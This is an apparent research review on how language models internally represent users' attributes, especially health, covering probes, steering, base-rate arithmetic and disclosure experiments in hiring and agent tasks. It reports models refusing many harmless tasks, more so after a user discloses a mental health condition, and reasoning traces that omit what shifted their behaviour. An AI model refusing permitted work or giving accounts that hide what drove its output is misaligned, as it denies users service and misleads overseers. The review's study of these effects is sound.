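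Choi and colleagues used the same tracing method to test their decoder. They found 14 neurons that contributed to the answer "France" when Llama named a user's country. As they turned these neurons up, Llama became more likely to answer "France", and the decoder's reading also rose. The decoder had not been trained on edits of this kind. This is good evidence that the decoder responds to something that affects Llama's answers, at least for countries.

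### Belief Self-Distillation

Holmov and colleagues' method, Belief Self-Distillation, replaces the large decoder with two matrices, one for reading the user model and one for changing it. The team first obtains the model's beliefs by asking it multiple-choice questions after each conversation. This gives a probability distribution b over the possible answers for each attribute.

It then uses two copies of the same language model, called the teacher and the student. Both are frozen, which means that training does not change their weights. The teacher processes the conversation without any question about the user. At the conversation's last token, the matrix A compresses the teacher's activations h, which are 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B, into a vector of 128 numbers:

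v = A h

The student receives a multiple-choice question but not the conversation. The matrix B turns v back into a vector of full length, which the team adds to the student's activations h_S at the same layer:

h̃_S = h_S + B v

The student then gives its own distribution of answers, b̂. Training adjusts A and B to make b̂ as close as possible to b. The measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over conversations and attributes:

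D_KL(b ‖ b̂) = Σ b · log(b / b̂)

The sum runs over the possible answers and is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose that after a conversation the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to the user having gone to university and 0.3 to their having only finished school. A student that has no information about the user and assigns 0.5 to each has a loss of 0.7 · ln(1.4) + 0.3 · ln(0.6), or about 0.08. The student can reduce this loss only by using what v contains about the conversation, so all the information it needs about the user must fit into v's 128 numbers.

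Holmov and colleagues trained the matrices for three models on about 50,000 texts, a mix of real conversations and prompts written to provoke harmful answers. Five of the 13 attributes are social or demographic, and the other eight include the user's intent and trust in AI. None of the 13 covers diagnoses or disabilities. The closest attribute to health is perceived emotional state, which OLMo-3-7B labeled "neutral" in 82 percent of conversations, leaving few examples of stress or sadness. Most illnesses would probably come up even less often.

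Compression lost little of the information that linear probes could extract. For Llama, probes that predicted the model's most likely answer reached a macro-F1 of 0.67 on v and 0.70 on the original activations. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for each value, so rare values count as much as common ones. Probes on random vectors scored 0.32, but random vectors are an easy baseline to beat. A stronger baseline would be the one Garg recommends, a classifier that counts n-grams in the conversation.

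To change the model's belief from "male" to "female", for example, the team took the average v for conversations in which the model answered "female" and subtracted the average for those in which it answered "male". The team scaled the difference to a fixed length and added it to the activations through B. The flip rate is the share of multiple-choice answers that changed to the target value. For comparison, the team steered with the same kind of difference computed from the original activations, and with random vectors.

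| Model | Flip rate, learned vector | Flip rate, original activations | Flip rate, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

Steering depends on the matrix B as well as the direction. Replacing B with a random matrix of the same kind made steering in Llama less effective for 85 of the 86 pairs of values.

The learned vector has an advantage in this comparison, because training optimized A and B to reproduce answers to the same multiple-choice questions used to measure success. There is less evidence that edits change ordinary replies. Holmov and colleagues give examples in which an edit changed a story's main character or which film the model recommended. They also found that changing Llama's estimate of a user's intent altered how often it refused harmful requests. A hiring company would need similar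 evidence for its summaries, because a chatbot could stop choosing "ill" on a questionnaire and still write about the applicant the same way.

Steering one attribute in Llama also changed the model's answers about the other 12, at an average rate of 37 percent, compared with 78 percent for the intended attribute. Steering with the original activations changed answers about even the intended attribute only 21 percent of the time. Unwanted changes in other attributes are a general problem for steering. An edit meant to remove an applicant's supposed illness might also change the model's estimate of their education or income.

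The network may not represent all 13 attributes separately. The directions for benign intent, trust in AI, tolerance of AI errors and a conversational style were nearly parallel in all three models, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 means the same direction. Holmov and colleagues conclude that the models represent these four attributes along a single axis. If questions about illness, stress and reliability also shared an axis, a vector trained on answers about illness would capture a more general impression of the applicant. Erasing that vector could then remove the general impression, including parts unrelated to health.

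Different models may represent users in similar ways. The team fitted a rotation that maps one model's user vectors onto another's, and tested it on conversations where the two models' beliefs about the user differed. The second model's probe recovered the first model's belief from the rotated vector in 53 to 54 percent of cases, compared with 30 percent for a random rotation. This transfer is too weak for an auditor to rely on when judging an individual applicant, but it suggests that findings about one model may be worth testing in others.

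### From stated facts to real conversations

Holmov and colleagues also tested whether probes trained on users' explicit statements can detect the beliefs a model forms in natural conversations. They put sentences such as "I don't have much money" before unrelated tasks and trained probes to predict the stated attribute. For Llama, these probes had a macro-F1 of 0.99 on new examples of the same kind but only 0.43 on natural conversations, where chance is about 0.34. For the other two models, macro-F1 fell from 0.98 to 0.39 in one and 0.40 in the other. Llama probes trained on the beliefs from natural conversations scored 0.70 on natural conversations and 0.72 on explicit statements.

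The natural conversations have subtler cues than the explicit examples, and their correct labels come from the model's answers to the multiple-choice questions instead of the user's statements. Both differences could contribute to the drop. Even so, the result limits what we can conclude from Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probes, which were trained on plain statements and then worked on names and occupations. A first name is a strong cue to gender, and their test messages contained little else. A health probe trained on "I have diabetes" might likewise recognize a user who takes metformin but fail on the job applicant's vaguer cues.

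### When the question produces the answer

All of these methods depend on eliciting the model's beliefs, and the beliefs it expresses can depend on how researchers ask. When Choi and colleagues had Llama write a third-person story about the user, the main character was almost always female, regardless of the preceding conversation. For gender, they found two requests that worked well with the 8B model, the fact box and the obituary. They found no request that avoided heavy bias for the other attributes they tried in PRISM, or for the 70B model.

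The obituary would be a poor choice for health, because obituaries so often mention a final illness that the model would probably invent one for anybody. Indirect requests may also fail to separate illness from tiredness. If the applicant asks for a plan for the first week at work, the chatbot may suggest a light schedule just because the applicant mentioned being tired. A useful request would get different answers for someone who is ill and someone who is only tired.

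Multiple-choice questions are easier to score, but they push the model toward an answer. Holmov and colleagues offered three options for gender and two for education, with no option for "cannot tell". They varied the wording and order of the options and averaged the results. On average across attributes, 72 to 78 percent of the versions agreed with the majority answer, compared with 92 to 95 percent for the user's intent. The team considers the answers stable overall but notes that they may depend on the procedure.

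Asking about health could create the estimate that the question is supposed to measure. Until someone asks, the hiring chatbot's network may represent the applicant's tiredness, career gap and request for flexible mornings as three unrelated facts. The question "Is this applicant chronically ill?" adds the idea of illness to the text. Attention can then combine the three facts at the position where the model answers, and the model may infer an illness that would not have affected an ordinary summary.

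Recording the activations before asking the question solves only part of this problem. The Transluce decoders and the student in Belief Self-Distillation receive activations from before the question, but they are language models, so they can infer the attribute themselves. For example, the vector v might contain only "tired", "out of work" and "wants flexible mornings", and the student might infer "chronically ill" after reading the question. Its answer would match the original model's answer to the question, so the loss would be just as low as if v had contained the illness itself. A correct answer from the student therefore shows that the activations held enough information to infer an illness, but not that the original model had already inferred one.

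Researchers could ask the model about something the conversation gives no evidence about, such as whether the applicant is left-handed, and offer "no evidence either way" as an answer. If the model still confidently picks a side, its answers about illness also deserve little trust. In a stronger test, which requires no health questions, researchers could edit the activations along the supposed illness direction while the chatbot writes its usual summary, then compare the result with the effect of random edits of the same size. If only the illness edit changes the recommendation, the direction affects the summary even when nobody asks about health. Researchers would still need to check that the edit had not changed the recommendation through some other attribute, such as how reliable the applicant seems.

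## What models encode about health

Researchers have to find a model's illness direction before they can edit it. Most research on user models has left health out, so the evidence comes from studies with other aims, such as measuring privacy risks or detecting depression in social media posts. These studies differ in whose health the model represents. "I've been on insulin since I was nine" is about the user, "My father has been on insulin since he was nine" is about someone else, and "How does insulin lower blood sugar?" only has a medical topic. Since all three mention insulin, they probably produce some of the same activations, but only an estimate about the user belongs to the user model. When a doctor pastes a patient's notes into a chatbot, the illness, race or gender that the network represents is probably the patient's.

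The categories can overlap. People who ask how insulin works are more likely than average to take it, so a question about a medical topic is also a weak cue about the user.

### Guessing health from what people write

In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) adapted a method from Staab and colleagues, who had shown that language models can infer personal attributes from ordinary writing. They took 240 profiles from a national US health survey, divided equally among people with low, moderate and serious psychological distress. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 played each person in a chat about their troubles, with instructions to treat personal information as private. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 played the chatbot without access to the profile. GPT-5.4 then read each transcript and tried to infer 21 attributes, giving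 up to three ranked guesses for each.

On average it made guesses about nine attributes per conversation, and its first guess was right 76.5 percent of the time. The results for health attributes varied widely:

| Attribute | Conversations with a guess (of 240) | First guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| Current or past mental health conditions | 234 | 94.9% |
| Psychological distress (three levels) | 230 | 64.8% |
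| Level of depression | 206 | 72.8% |
| How often depressed | 152 | 50.7% |
| Current medications | 12 | 83.3% |
| Current or past physical health conditions | 1 | 100% |
| Pregnancy | 0 | no data |

In the most revealing conversation, the guesses included the correct value for 15 of the 21 attributes. The guesses described a 43-year-old woman who worked as a medical practitioner, lived with her child, had anxiety and depression, and had received counseling within the past year but was no longer in therapy. Users in low distress revealed about as much as users in serious distress.

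These figures are about the user's own health, but the user is a language model playing a role in a mental health chat, so a guess that the person has some mental health condition already has a good chance of being right. When the team ran GPT-5.4 on transcripts of real counseling sessions, it guessed a level of depression in 27 percent of them, compared with 86 percent of the synthetic chats. It guessed pregnancy status in 28 percent of the real sessions and none of the synthetic ones. Nobody could check the guesses about real clients because the transcripts came without profiles, and some of the pregnancy guesses may have been "not pregnant" for men.

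The team also counted an attribute as disclosed whenever GPT-5.4 made a guess about it. The count therefore includes both users who mention their therapist and users whose depression GPT-5.4 inferred from cues. The job applicant who gets tired easily belongs to the second group, and the study doesn't show how accurate the guesses are for that group alone.

For *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (Ding, Zelazny and colleagues, 2026), 80 adolescents recruited through a study of depression and suicide risk donated their private Instagram messages and filled in eight questionnaires. The questionnaires ask about experiences over the past month, such as whether social media interfered with sleep, and do not give a diagnosis. Ten open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters then predicted the answers from that month's messages.

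The best method searched the messages for phrases people might use in a chat, such as "{someone} went to bed but was still awake at {time}", and gave the models what it found. The table shows the ten models' average results with this method. For the third column, the team divided each scale into four equal bands and checked whether the prediction fell into the right band.

| Questionnaire | Average error (share of the scale) | Predictions in the right band | Correlation with participants' scores |
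|---|---|---|---|
| Negative experiences with peers | 8% | 90% | 0.27 |
| Discrimination | 13% | 61% | 0.31 |
| Communication about mental health | 18% | 51% | 0.38 |
| Comparing oneself with others | 17% | 51% | −0.14 |
| Belonging | 24% | 31% | 0.05 |
| Sleep disturbance | 26% | 30% | 0.05 |
| Problematic internet use | 26% | 36% | −0.23 |
| Social support | 31% | 26% | −0.22 |

A model can have a small average error without being able to tell participants apart. The models' predictions for "comparing oneself with others" were off by an average of only 17 percent of the scale, but participants with higher scores tended to get slightly lower predictions. The predictions also varied less than half as much as the real scores. Giving everyone a score near the average would also keep the error small, without distinguishing one participant from another.

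To find out what went wrong, the team examined 204 of the models' reasoning traces, half from predictions with low errors and half from predictions with high ones. The models often mistook visible behavior for private experience. In one trace, a model noted that friends had listened and offered practical help, and predicted a social support score of 3.8 for a participant who had reported 0. In other traces, models assumed that something was absent because they found no evidence of it. One model found no message linking anxiety or tiredness to social media and predicted 0 for problematic internet use, but the participant's score was 3.33.

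Some errors occurred because models confused the participant with other people. In one case, a model found several mentions of suicidal thoughts and replies the participant had written to friends who confided in them. It combined these and predicted 3.5 for communication about mental health, when the participant had reported 0. In traces with low errors, models distinguished more carefully between the participant and others. In one, the model excluded an insult because it was aimed at someone else.

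Ding and colleagues recommend that such systems distinguish between what they observed, what they inferred and what remains unknown, and decline to answer when there is too little evidence. Following this advice, the hiring chatbot could record that the applicant gets tired easily and treat illness as one possible explanation that the interview does not establish. The chatbot has only a single interview, and the ten models could not rank adolescents by sleep disturbance even with a month of private messages.

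*A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) concludes that language models can help with psychological assessment but cannot replace validated tests or clinical judgment when the stakes are high. Letting the model ask the questions may not help much. In one study the survey reviews, GPT-4 interviewed people about their personalities, and the highest correlation between its ratings and standard tests was 0.443.

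In all of this work, someone asked a model to assess a person, so the results don't show whether a chatbot forms such estimates without being asked.

### Directions for depression and self-harm

The most detailed study of how a network represents an illness is *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026). It examines Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google with 62 layers. The study uses the version not yet trained as a chatbot, because safety training might distort how the network represents symptoms.

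The team collected 51 short symptom descriptions from diagnostic manuals, questionnaires and rating scales. Psychiatrists sorted them into mood, somatic symptoms and suicidality. Somatic symptoms are bodily ones such as poor sleep, loss of appetite and fatigue, so the job applicant's tiredness would fit here if it came from depression. For each description, the team recorded the residual stream at every token and compared the three groups layer by layer:

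pseudo-F = [squared distances between groups / (g − 1)] / [squared distances within groups / (n − g)]

Here g is the number of groups, 3, and n is the number of descriptions, 51. A high value means the groups lie far apart relative to the spread within each group. Only layers where the groups had a similar spread were eligible, because a difference in spread can also raise the value. The highest eligible value, 6.91, was at layer 21, and two other distance measures also peaked there.

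The average activation of each group at layer 21 became its symptom vector. The three vectors are nearly parallel, so simply multiplying and adding would give a passage similar scores for all three. The team corrected for the overlap:

β = G⁺ V c

The vector c is the passage's average activation, V contains the three symptom vectors as rows, and G = VVᵀ measures how much they overlap. G⁺ is a form of inverse that still works when the vectors are almost parallel. β gives the amount of each symptom vector in the passage. For the phrase "dogs jump" from the two-number network, the same calculation would return exactly one "dogs" and one "jump", even though those two vectors aren't perpendicular.

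The researchers then scored 423 new passages from a memoir of depression, a clinical handbook and Reddit, and compared the scores with clinicians' labels. These are the median scores:

| Clinicians' label | Mood score | Somatic score | Suicidality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | −0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| Somatic | −0.64 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Suicidality | −0.74 | 0.34 | 1.40 |

The vectors' scores agree with the clinicians' labels in that the group with the matching label has the highest median in each column. But in all three rows, the suicidality score is the highest, so a program that picked the highest score would label a typical passage about low mood or poor sleep as suicidal. The scores are therefore useful for ranking passages by one symptom, but not for identifying which symptom a given passage describes.

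Zhu and colleagues also built a single depression vector by averaging the three symptom vectors and subtracting the average activation for nine positive texts, including excerpts from Tolstoy and the US Constitution. They used it to score the 423 depressive passages and 423 descriptions of happy moments. A randomly chosen depressive passage scores higher than a randomly chosen happy one 78.9 percent of the time (an area under the curve, or AUC, of 0.789), compared with 50 percent by chance. The two groups' scores overlap so much that the team doesn't consider the vector a reliable classifier of individual passages.

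Happy moments are also an easy comparison, because a vector that represented sadness or medical vocabulary would pass the same test. The happy moment with the highest depression score was "Their sore throat cleared up". We'd expect this if the vector partly tracked illness as a topic, though one sentence is weak evidence. Passages about grief or a broken leg would be a harder test.

In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) trained linear probes to detect self-harm in social media posts, using four models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best AUCs were between 0.70 and 0.82 on one collection of posts and between 0.92 and 0.97 on the other. AUCs differed more between the collections than between most of the models, so a single figure for how well models represent self-harm would mean little. Many posts in the harder collection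 used figurative language. Its comparison posts contained no profanity, drugs or other sensitive content, so a probe could score well there by detecting sensitive content in general.

False alarms on the harder collection came mostly from mental health advocacy, posts with content warnings, and descriptions of another person's crisis. The probes therefore respond to the topic and to other people's health as well as to the writer's own state.

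The two researchers also computed a self-harm direction at each layer by subtracting the average activation for ordinary posts from the average for self-harm posts. Directions from the first and last thirds of a network were close to perpendicular, with average cosine similarities between 0.14 and 0.38, so a direction found in an early layer would be of little use in a late one. In Gemma-3-4B, the probes were among the most accurate, but the single direction separated the posts less well than in any other model. The researchers infer that the network spreads the information over many dimensions, so removing one direction might leave much of it in place.

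A vector from a mental health study can represent whether an answer is correct rather than whether someone has a mental health condition. Ravenda, Raballo and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating through the hidden embedding space*, computed one vector for each of the 21 items on a depression questionnaire. A language model had to judge whether a Reddit post helps to answer an item about its writer. For an item about sadness, the correct answer is yes if the writer has been sad for years and no if the post is about a friend who is feeling down. The team paired each post with both answers and subtracted the average activation for wrong answers from the average for correct ones. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activations made its judgments more accurate. But because the correct answers can include both a yes for a sad writer and a no for a writer with a sad friend, the vector may not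 distinguish between the two writers.

### From depressive text to a depressed user

The depression vector in Gemma cannot show that a chatbot believes its user is depressed, because of how Zhu and colleagues prepared their texts. In a pilot, the descriptions from one source had formed a separate cluster merely because they were bullet-point lists. To remove such differences in style, the team had Claude Opus 4 rewrite every passage in the third person, so that "I went on a successful date" became "They went on a successful date". This also removed the most obvious clue to whose experience a passage describes, so "They can't sleep" could be about the user, a patient or a character in a novel.

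The depression score also differs from an estimate about the user in its timing. The score averages activations across the depressive passage, so it measures what the network computes while processing a description of depression. An estimate about the user has to persist after the passage ends. If someone writes that they can't get out of bed and then asks about train times, the estimate should still be detectable when the model prepares its answer about trains. As with any health probe, the reading should also be weaker if the user says their sister can't get out of bed, and changing the estimate should change some replies.

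Researchers at Anthropic have found an estimate that lasts in this way, though it isn't about health. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The first model learns to write descriptions that allow a more accurate reconstruction. Nobody asks it about the user, so there is less risk that a question about illness produces the answer. Its descriptions included users' gender and occupation when the network could infer them from the context.

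The team applied this method to an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English messages in other languages. In one conversation, the descriptions indicated that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it replied in Russian. This representation appeared before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still replied in Russian when the team changed "vodka" to "champagne". The team traced the behavior to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

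In this case, the model formed an unfounded estimate about the user from weak cues. The estimate persisted, and a matching change in the output followed. A mistaken estimate of an applicant's illness could work the same way. The method might reveal such an estimate, but the descriptions it produces often contain false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put more trust in broad themes that recur across many tokens, so a single mention of chronic fatigue syndrome in the description of one activation would be weak evidence of such an estimate.

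### What is missing for health

Searches up to December 2026 found no probe for chronic illness, disability, pregnancy or psychosis as an attribute of the user. For distress, the nearest work is the self-harm probes and Holmov and colleagues' "perceived emotional state". The searches also found no system card (a company's report on its tests of a new model) that describes internal features for users' health. They were not exhaustive and may have missed published or unpublished work.

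Language models probably form internal estimates of users' health at least sometimes, although there are no published probes for them. Models can infer mental health conditions from conversations when asked, and they form estimates of other attributes without being asked. But no one has measured how accurate the health estimates are or identified a layer to read them from, and there is no evidence on whether a network represents "disabled" as one attribute or as many unrelated conditions. Studies of how models respond when a user discloses a condition can't answer these questions, because they measure outputs rather than internal representations.

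### How many alarms would be false

The earlier example of a rare illness, in which 11 out of 12 flags were mistaken, is one case of a general formula. The formula uses two figures for a detector's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of ill people it flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people it doesn't flag. The probability that a flagged person is actually ill also depends on the prevalence, which is the share of all people who have the illness:

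P(ill | flagged) = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose 2 percent of applicants are ill and a detector has a sensitivity and specificity of 90 percent each. Out of 1,000 applicants, 20 are ill, and the detector flags 18 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 healthy applicants, so about 16 percent of those flagged are ill (18 / 116). For half of the flags to be right at the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to be about 98 percent.

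The depression vector would do much worse. If the scores for both kinds of text followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.789 would allow sensitivity and specificity of about 71.5 percent each. At a prevalence of 2 percent, the vector would correctly flag 14 applicants and wrongly flag 279, so only about one flag in 20 would be right. This estimate assumes the vector works as well on job interviews as it did on memoirs and happy moments, which is unlikely.

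An auditor who probes the hiring chatbot also has to account for the probe's own errors. Suppose the chatbot's network makes the errors in the first example, and so represents 116 of the 1,000 applicants as ill, although only 18 of those 116 are. If the probe detects this representation with a sensitivity and specificity of 90 percent, it will flag about 104 of the 116, plus 88 of the other 884. About 54 percent of the flagged applicants will then be people the network does represent as ill. This percentage depends on how often the network represents applicants as ill, which can be much higher than the prevalence of the illness.

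The applicant who gets tired easily also mentions a two-year gap and a need for flexible mornings, and chronic illness is presumably more common among people who mention all three than among the 1,000 applicants overall. If 20 percent of this group were chronically ill (an invented figure), and the detector kept its 90 percent sensitivity and specificity within the group, 69 percent of its flags would be right. But the detector probably relies on the same three cues. If it flags everyone who mentions all of them, its specificity within the group is zero, and only 20 percent of its flags are right. To do better, it would need another cue that separates ill applicants from tired parents, and the interview may not contain one.

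## When a health condition changes the model's output

To test whether a user's health affects a model's output, researchers repeat the same task and vary only the information the model gets about the user. In most of these experiments, the user states the condition outright, so the results show how models respond to disclosure. They apply to conditions a model infers only if it responds to an inferred condition somewhat as it does to a stated one.

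### One sentence about mental health

*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) tested eight models as agents that could use software tools and work through a task in several steps. The tasks came from AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs harmful requests with harmless counterparts. Each model attempted 176 harmless tasks under three conditions. In the first, it received only the task. In the second, the task followed a short biography of a project coordinator who likes reading, films and occasional travel. In the third, the same biography ended with the sentence "I have a mental health condition." GPT-4o, which had no access to the biography, scored how well each run completed the task.

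Claude Opus 4.5's average score fell from 59.5 percent without a biography to 50.7 percent with one and 44.6 percent with the disclosure. GPT-5.2's score fell from 62.3 to 55.7 to 51.9 percent. More than half of each drop came from the biography, before the user had mentioned mental health at all. The table separates the two effects, in percentage points:

| Model | Effect of the biography | Further effect of the disclosure (95% interval) | q-value for the disclosure | Further change in refusals |
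|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −8.8 | −6.2 (−11.2 to −1.3) | 0.073 | +8.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.1 | −5.0 (−9.2 to −1.1) | 0.073 | +2.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | −6.6 | −3.8 (−8.5 to 1.0) | 0.187 | +0.6 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +1.4 | −3.6 (−6.9 to −0.5) | 0.081 | −0.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −9.6 | −3.2 (−7.2 to 0.5) | 0.187 | +4.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −4.0 | −1.3 (−5.1 to 2.4) | 0.619 | +0.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.0 | −1.2 (−5.4 to 2.8) | 0.619 | −0.6 |
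| Gemini 3 Flash | −1.4 | −0.7 (−4.4 to 2.9) | 0.724 | +1.1 |

Three of the intervals exclude zero, but none of the eight q-values is below 0.05, so the experiment doesn't establish an effect of the disclosure for any particular model. With eight independent tests at p < 0.05, chance alone produces at least one positive result about a third of the time (1 − 0.95⁸ = 0.34). The q-values correct for this by ranking the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplying each by the number of tests divided by its rank. Sonnet's p-value of 0.018 ranks second, which gives a q-value of 0.018 × 8/2, or about 0.07.

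However, all eight scores fell. If the disclosure made no difference, each score would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and all eight would fall only about once in 256 tries. The disclosure probably lowers scores slightly, by about 3 points on average, though the data can't show which models it affects.

Opus refused 14 more tasks after the disclosure, which may account for much of its lower score. GPT-5.2 refused only one more, so if its drop is real, it is mostly due to poorer work. Even with no biography in the prompt, Opus refused 28 percent of these harmless tasks, presumably because they resemble harmful ones. A disclosure may therefore matter less in ordinary office work.

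Yildirim also replaced the mental health sentence with "I have a chronic health condition" or "I have a physical disability" for three of the models. Neither sentence significantly changed any model's score on harmless tasks compared with the biography alone. When Yildirim compared the disclosures with each other, only DeepSeek did significantly better with the chronic condition than with the mental health condition, by 3.7 points, so these results don't show that mental health is a special case. In this smaller comparison, the mental health effects for DeepSeek and Sonnet do reach significance (q = 0.042 for both), because the correction covers three tests instead of eight.

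Yildirim doesn't attribute the effect to stigma. A model might treat the disclosure as a sign of vulnerability and become more cautious, or the extra text might distract it from the task. A separate safety filter might also react to the words "mental health", in which case editing the model's activations wouldn't help. Nobody has published the same test on the newer models released since this experiment.

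### Advice for autistic users

Disclosure had much larger effects when users asked for personal advice. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 dilemmas based on stereotypes about autism and had language models produce 120 variations of each. In one dilemma, coworkers invite a tired user out for drinks, and the user asks whether to go. Six models answered each variation ten times with a disclosure such as "I am autistic" and ten times without one.

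Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended declining social invitations in 74.4 percent of answers to users who disclosed autism and 15.5 percent of answers to those who didn't. The team measures such a gap relative to the larger of the two rates:

Δ = |P_disclosed − P_undisclosed| / max(P_disclosed, P_undisclosed)

Here Δ is (74.4 − 15.5) / 74.4, or 0.79. On average, the six models were about 2.4 times as likely to advise users to decline after disclosure. Most models also steered autistic users away from dates, confrontations and unfamiliar choices. Of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype, 36 showed a significant change.

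These effects are much larger than Yildirim's, partly because the team designed the dilemmas so that both options were reasonable and the stereotyped trait would affect the choice. By contrast, a project coordinator's mental health has no obvious bearing on most agent tasks.

The models did not simply treat "autistic" as shorthand for the stereotyped traits. In a separate test, the users described the trait itself, for example by saying that they had poor social skills. If autism were shorthand for such traits, both should have changed the advice most in the same variations, but the correlation between the two effects averaged only 0.01 to 0.33, depending on the model. Removing a model's estimate that the user is introverted might therefore leave much of the effect of autism in place.

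### Disability in job applications

The experiment closest to the hiring example is in Kamruzzaman and Kim's *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (2025). They had five small models choose one of three candidates for each of 16 occupations, from cashier to data scientist. The candidates had the same name, gender, race and qualifications, but one disclosed a past or present disability, one denied ever having had one, and one declined to answer. The prompt defined disability broadly enough to include depression, diabetes and past cancer.

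All five models chose the candidate without a disability most often. Llama 3.2 and Mistral preferred the candidate who declined to answer over the one with a disability, but GPT-4o mini did the opposite.

GPT-4o mini ranked the candidate who declined to say whether they had a disability below the one with a known disability. Inferring a disability from the refusal can't fully explain this, because a possible disability should count against a candidate no more than a certain one. Something else about the refusal must also have lowered the ranking, perhaps that it seemed evasive. Applicants who keep their health private can therefore be ranked lower even if the model infers nothing about it.

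When asked for reasons, the models often gave explanations based on the assumption that people with disabilities need accommodations or adapt less easily. One explanation from Mistral treated a candidate's statement that they had no disability as a sign of confidence. Such explanations may not describe what caused the choice, but they would still be harmful in a recruiter's summary.

The design can't show how large the penalty is. When candidates are otherwise identical and the model has to choose one, even a tiny preference can decide every case. A recruiter would want to know how much better qualified a candidate with a disability must be for the model to choose them.

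*Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) offers a rough answer for one model, GPT-4. The model compared a graduate student's résumé with versions that added a leadership award, a scholarship, a panel appearance and a student organization, all related to disability. These additions made the résumé stronger, but GPT-4 ranked the version with them first in only 15 of 60 trials. The version that mentioned depression came first in 2 of 10 trials, and the one that mentioned autism in none. In other tests, adding awards unrelated to disability brought no penalty.

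With ten trials per condition, the differences between conditions are uncertain. GPT-4 was also inconsistent, rating two identical résumés as tied in only 7 of 10 trials. A custom version instructed to value disability justice and inclusion ranked the stronger résumé first in 37 of 60 trials, but still in only 2 of 10 for depression, so an instruction that helps people with disabilities on average can apparently fail for a particular condition.

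*ABLEIST* (Phutane, Jung and colleagues, 2025) examined how six models wrote about job candidates in 2,820 hiring scenarios. It found sharply more tokenism, among other harms, for candidates with disabilities who also belonged to a marginalized gender or caste.

Results from older models may not hold for current ones. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) compared 14 models from GPT-3.5 onward on pairs of résumés that signaled different races or genders. The direction of the bias reversed across model generations. The study doesn't cover disability, but if training can reverse a racial bias, it may also have changed how models treat applicants with disabilities.

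### Estimates with little effect

A model can infer a lot about a user without changing its advice much. The August 2026 emoji tests also covered three large commercial models, GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5. Two invented users asked the same question about salary, one after mentioning Aspen and boarding school, the other after mentioning double shifts and trouble heating an apartment. Gemini recommended about $147,500 to the first user and $145,000 to the second. Asked afterward what the users earned, Gemini estimated $800,000 to $1 million for the first and about $85,000 for the second. The income estimates differed roughly tenfold, while the recommended salaries differed by about 2 percent. Claude showed a similar pattern, and GPT-5.6 declined to estimate an income.

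The question about income came after the advice, so it could not have influenced the advice. But the question may have produced the income estimate, and a question about illness might similarly produce an estimate of the user's health.

Medical advice also barely changed. The experimenter described chest symptoms under names associated with different genders and ethnicities, and all 40 replies recommended a medical evaluation. This is only somewhat reassuring, because chest symptoms call for an evaluation in anyone. A bias might appear only with milder complaints, where a model could reasonably recommend an evaluation or not.

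Recommendations for books and travel did change. A cheerful request with an emoji was more likely to get romance novels, while a blunt request was more likely to get science fiction and thrillers. Travel advice emphasized safety and wellness for users who seemed female, and included more about surfing and nightlife for users who seemed male. The emoji may have affected the book recommendations by making the request sound playful, without the model estimating the user's gender.

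The experimenter suspects that training has made large models ignore identity where using it would look like discrimination, but not where it would look like personalization. If this is right and extends to health, a large model might represent an applicant as ill and still write a fair summary. But nobody has tested this for health, and companies may well use small models for screening because they cost less. In three small open models, raising the internal estimate of the user's socioeconomic status increased recommended salaries by 141 percent.

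Reading a model's written reasoning isn't a reliable way to check whether a health condition changed its output. Zhong and colleagues studied how models respond to well-known AI researchers, and compared 24 models on one researcher who had caused especially large shifts. The researcher's name lowered 22 of the models' confidence in predictions about their own behavior. Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, mentioned the user's identity in 30 percent of its reasoning traces. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3 percent, although their behavior still shifted.

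Models mentioned the user more often when the prompt described the user's expertise than when it gave a famous name. If the same holds for health, a condition the user states would be easier to find in the model's reasoning than one the model infers from cues.

Zhong and colleagues' results also show that an average can hide large effects on individuals. When their requests bordered on harmful, famous AI researchers were on average refused about as often as ordinary people. But one of them received substantive help 8 percentage points more often than the average person, and another 13 points less often. A small average effect for "users with disabilities" could similarly hide better treatment of users with some conditions and worse treatment of users with others.

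### The choice of cue

Experiments on health usually state the condition because this is easy to control, but the choice of cue can determine the result. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) conveyed a user's age, gender or race to seven models in six ways and collected over 10 million responses. They tested 24 combinations of task and attribute for significant differences between groups. They found differences in 20 combinations when users stated the attribute in their message, in 9 when the cue was real people's earlier conversations, and in only one when it was a name in the system prompt.

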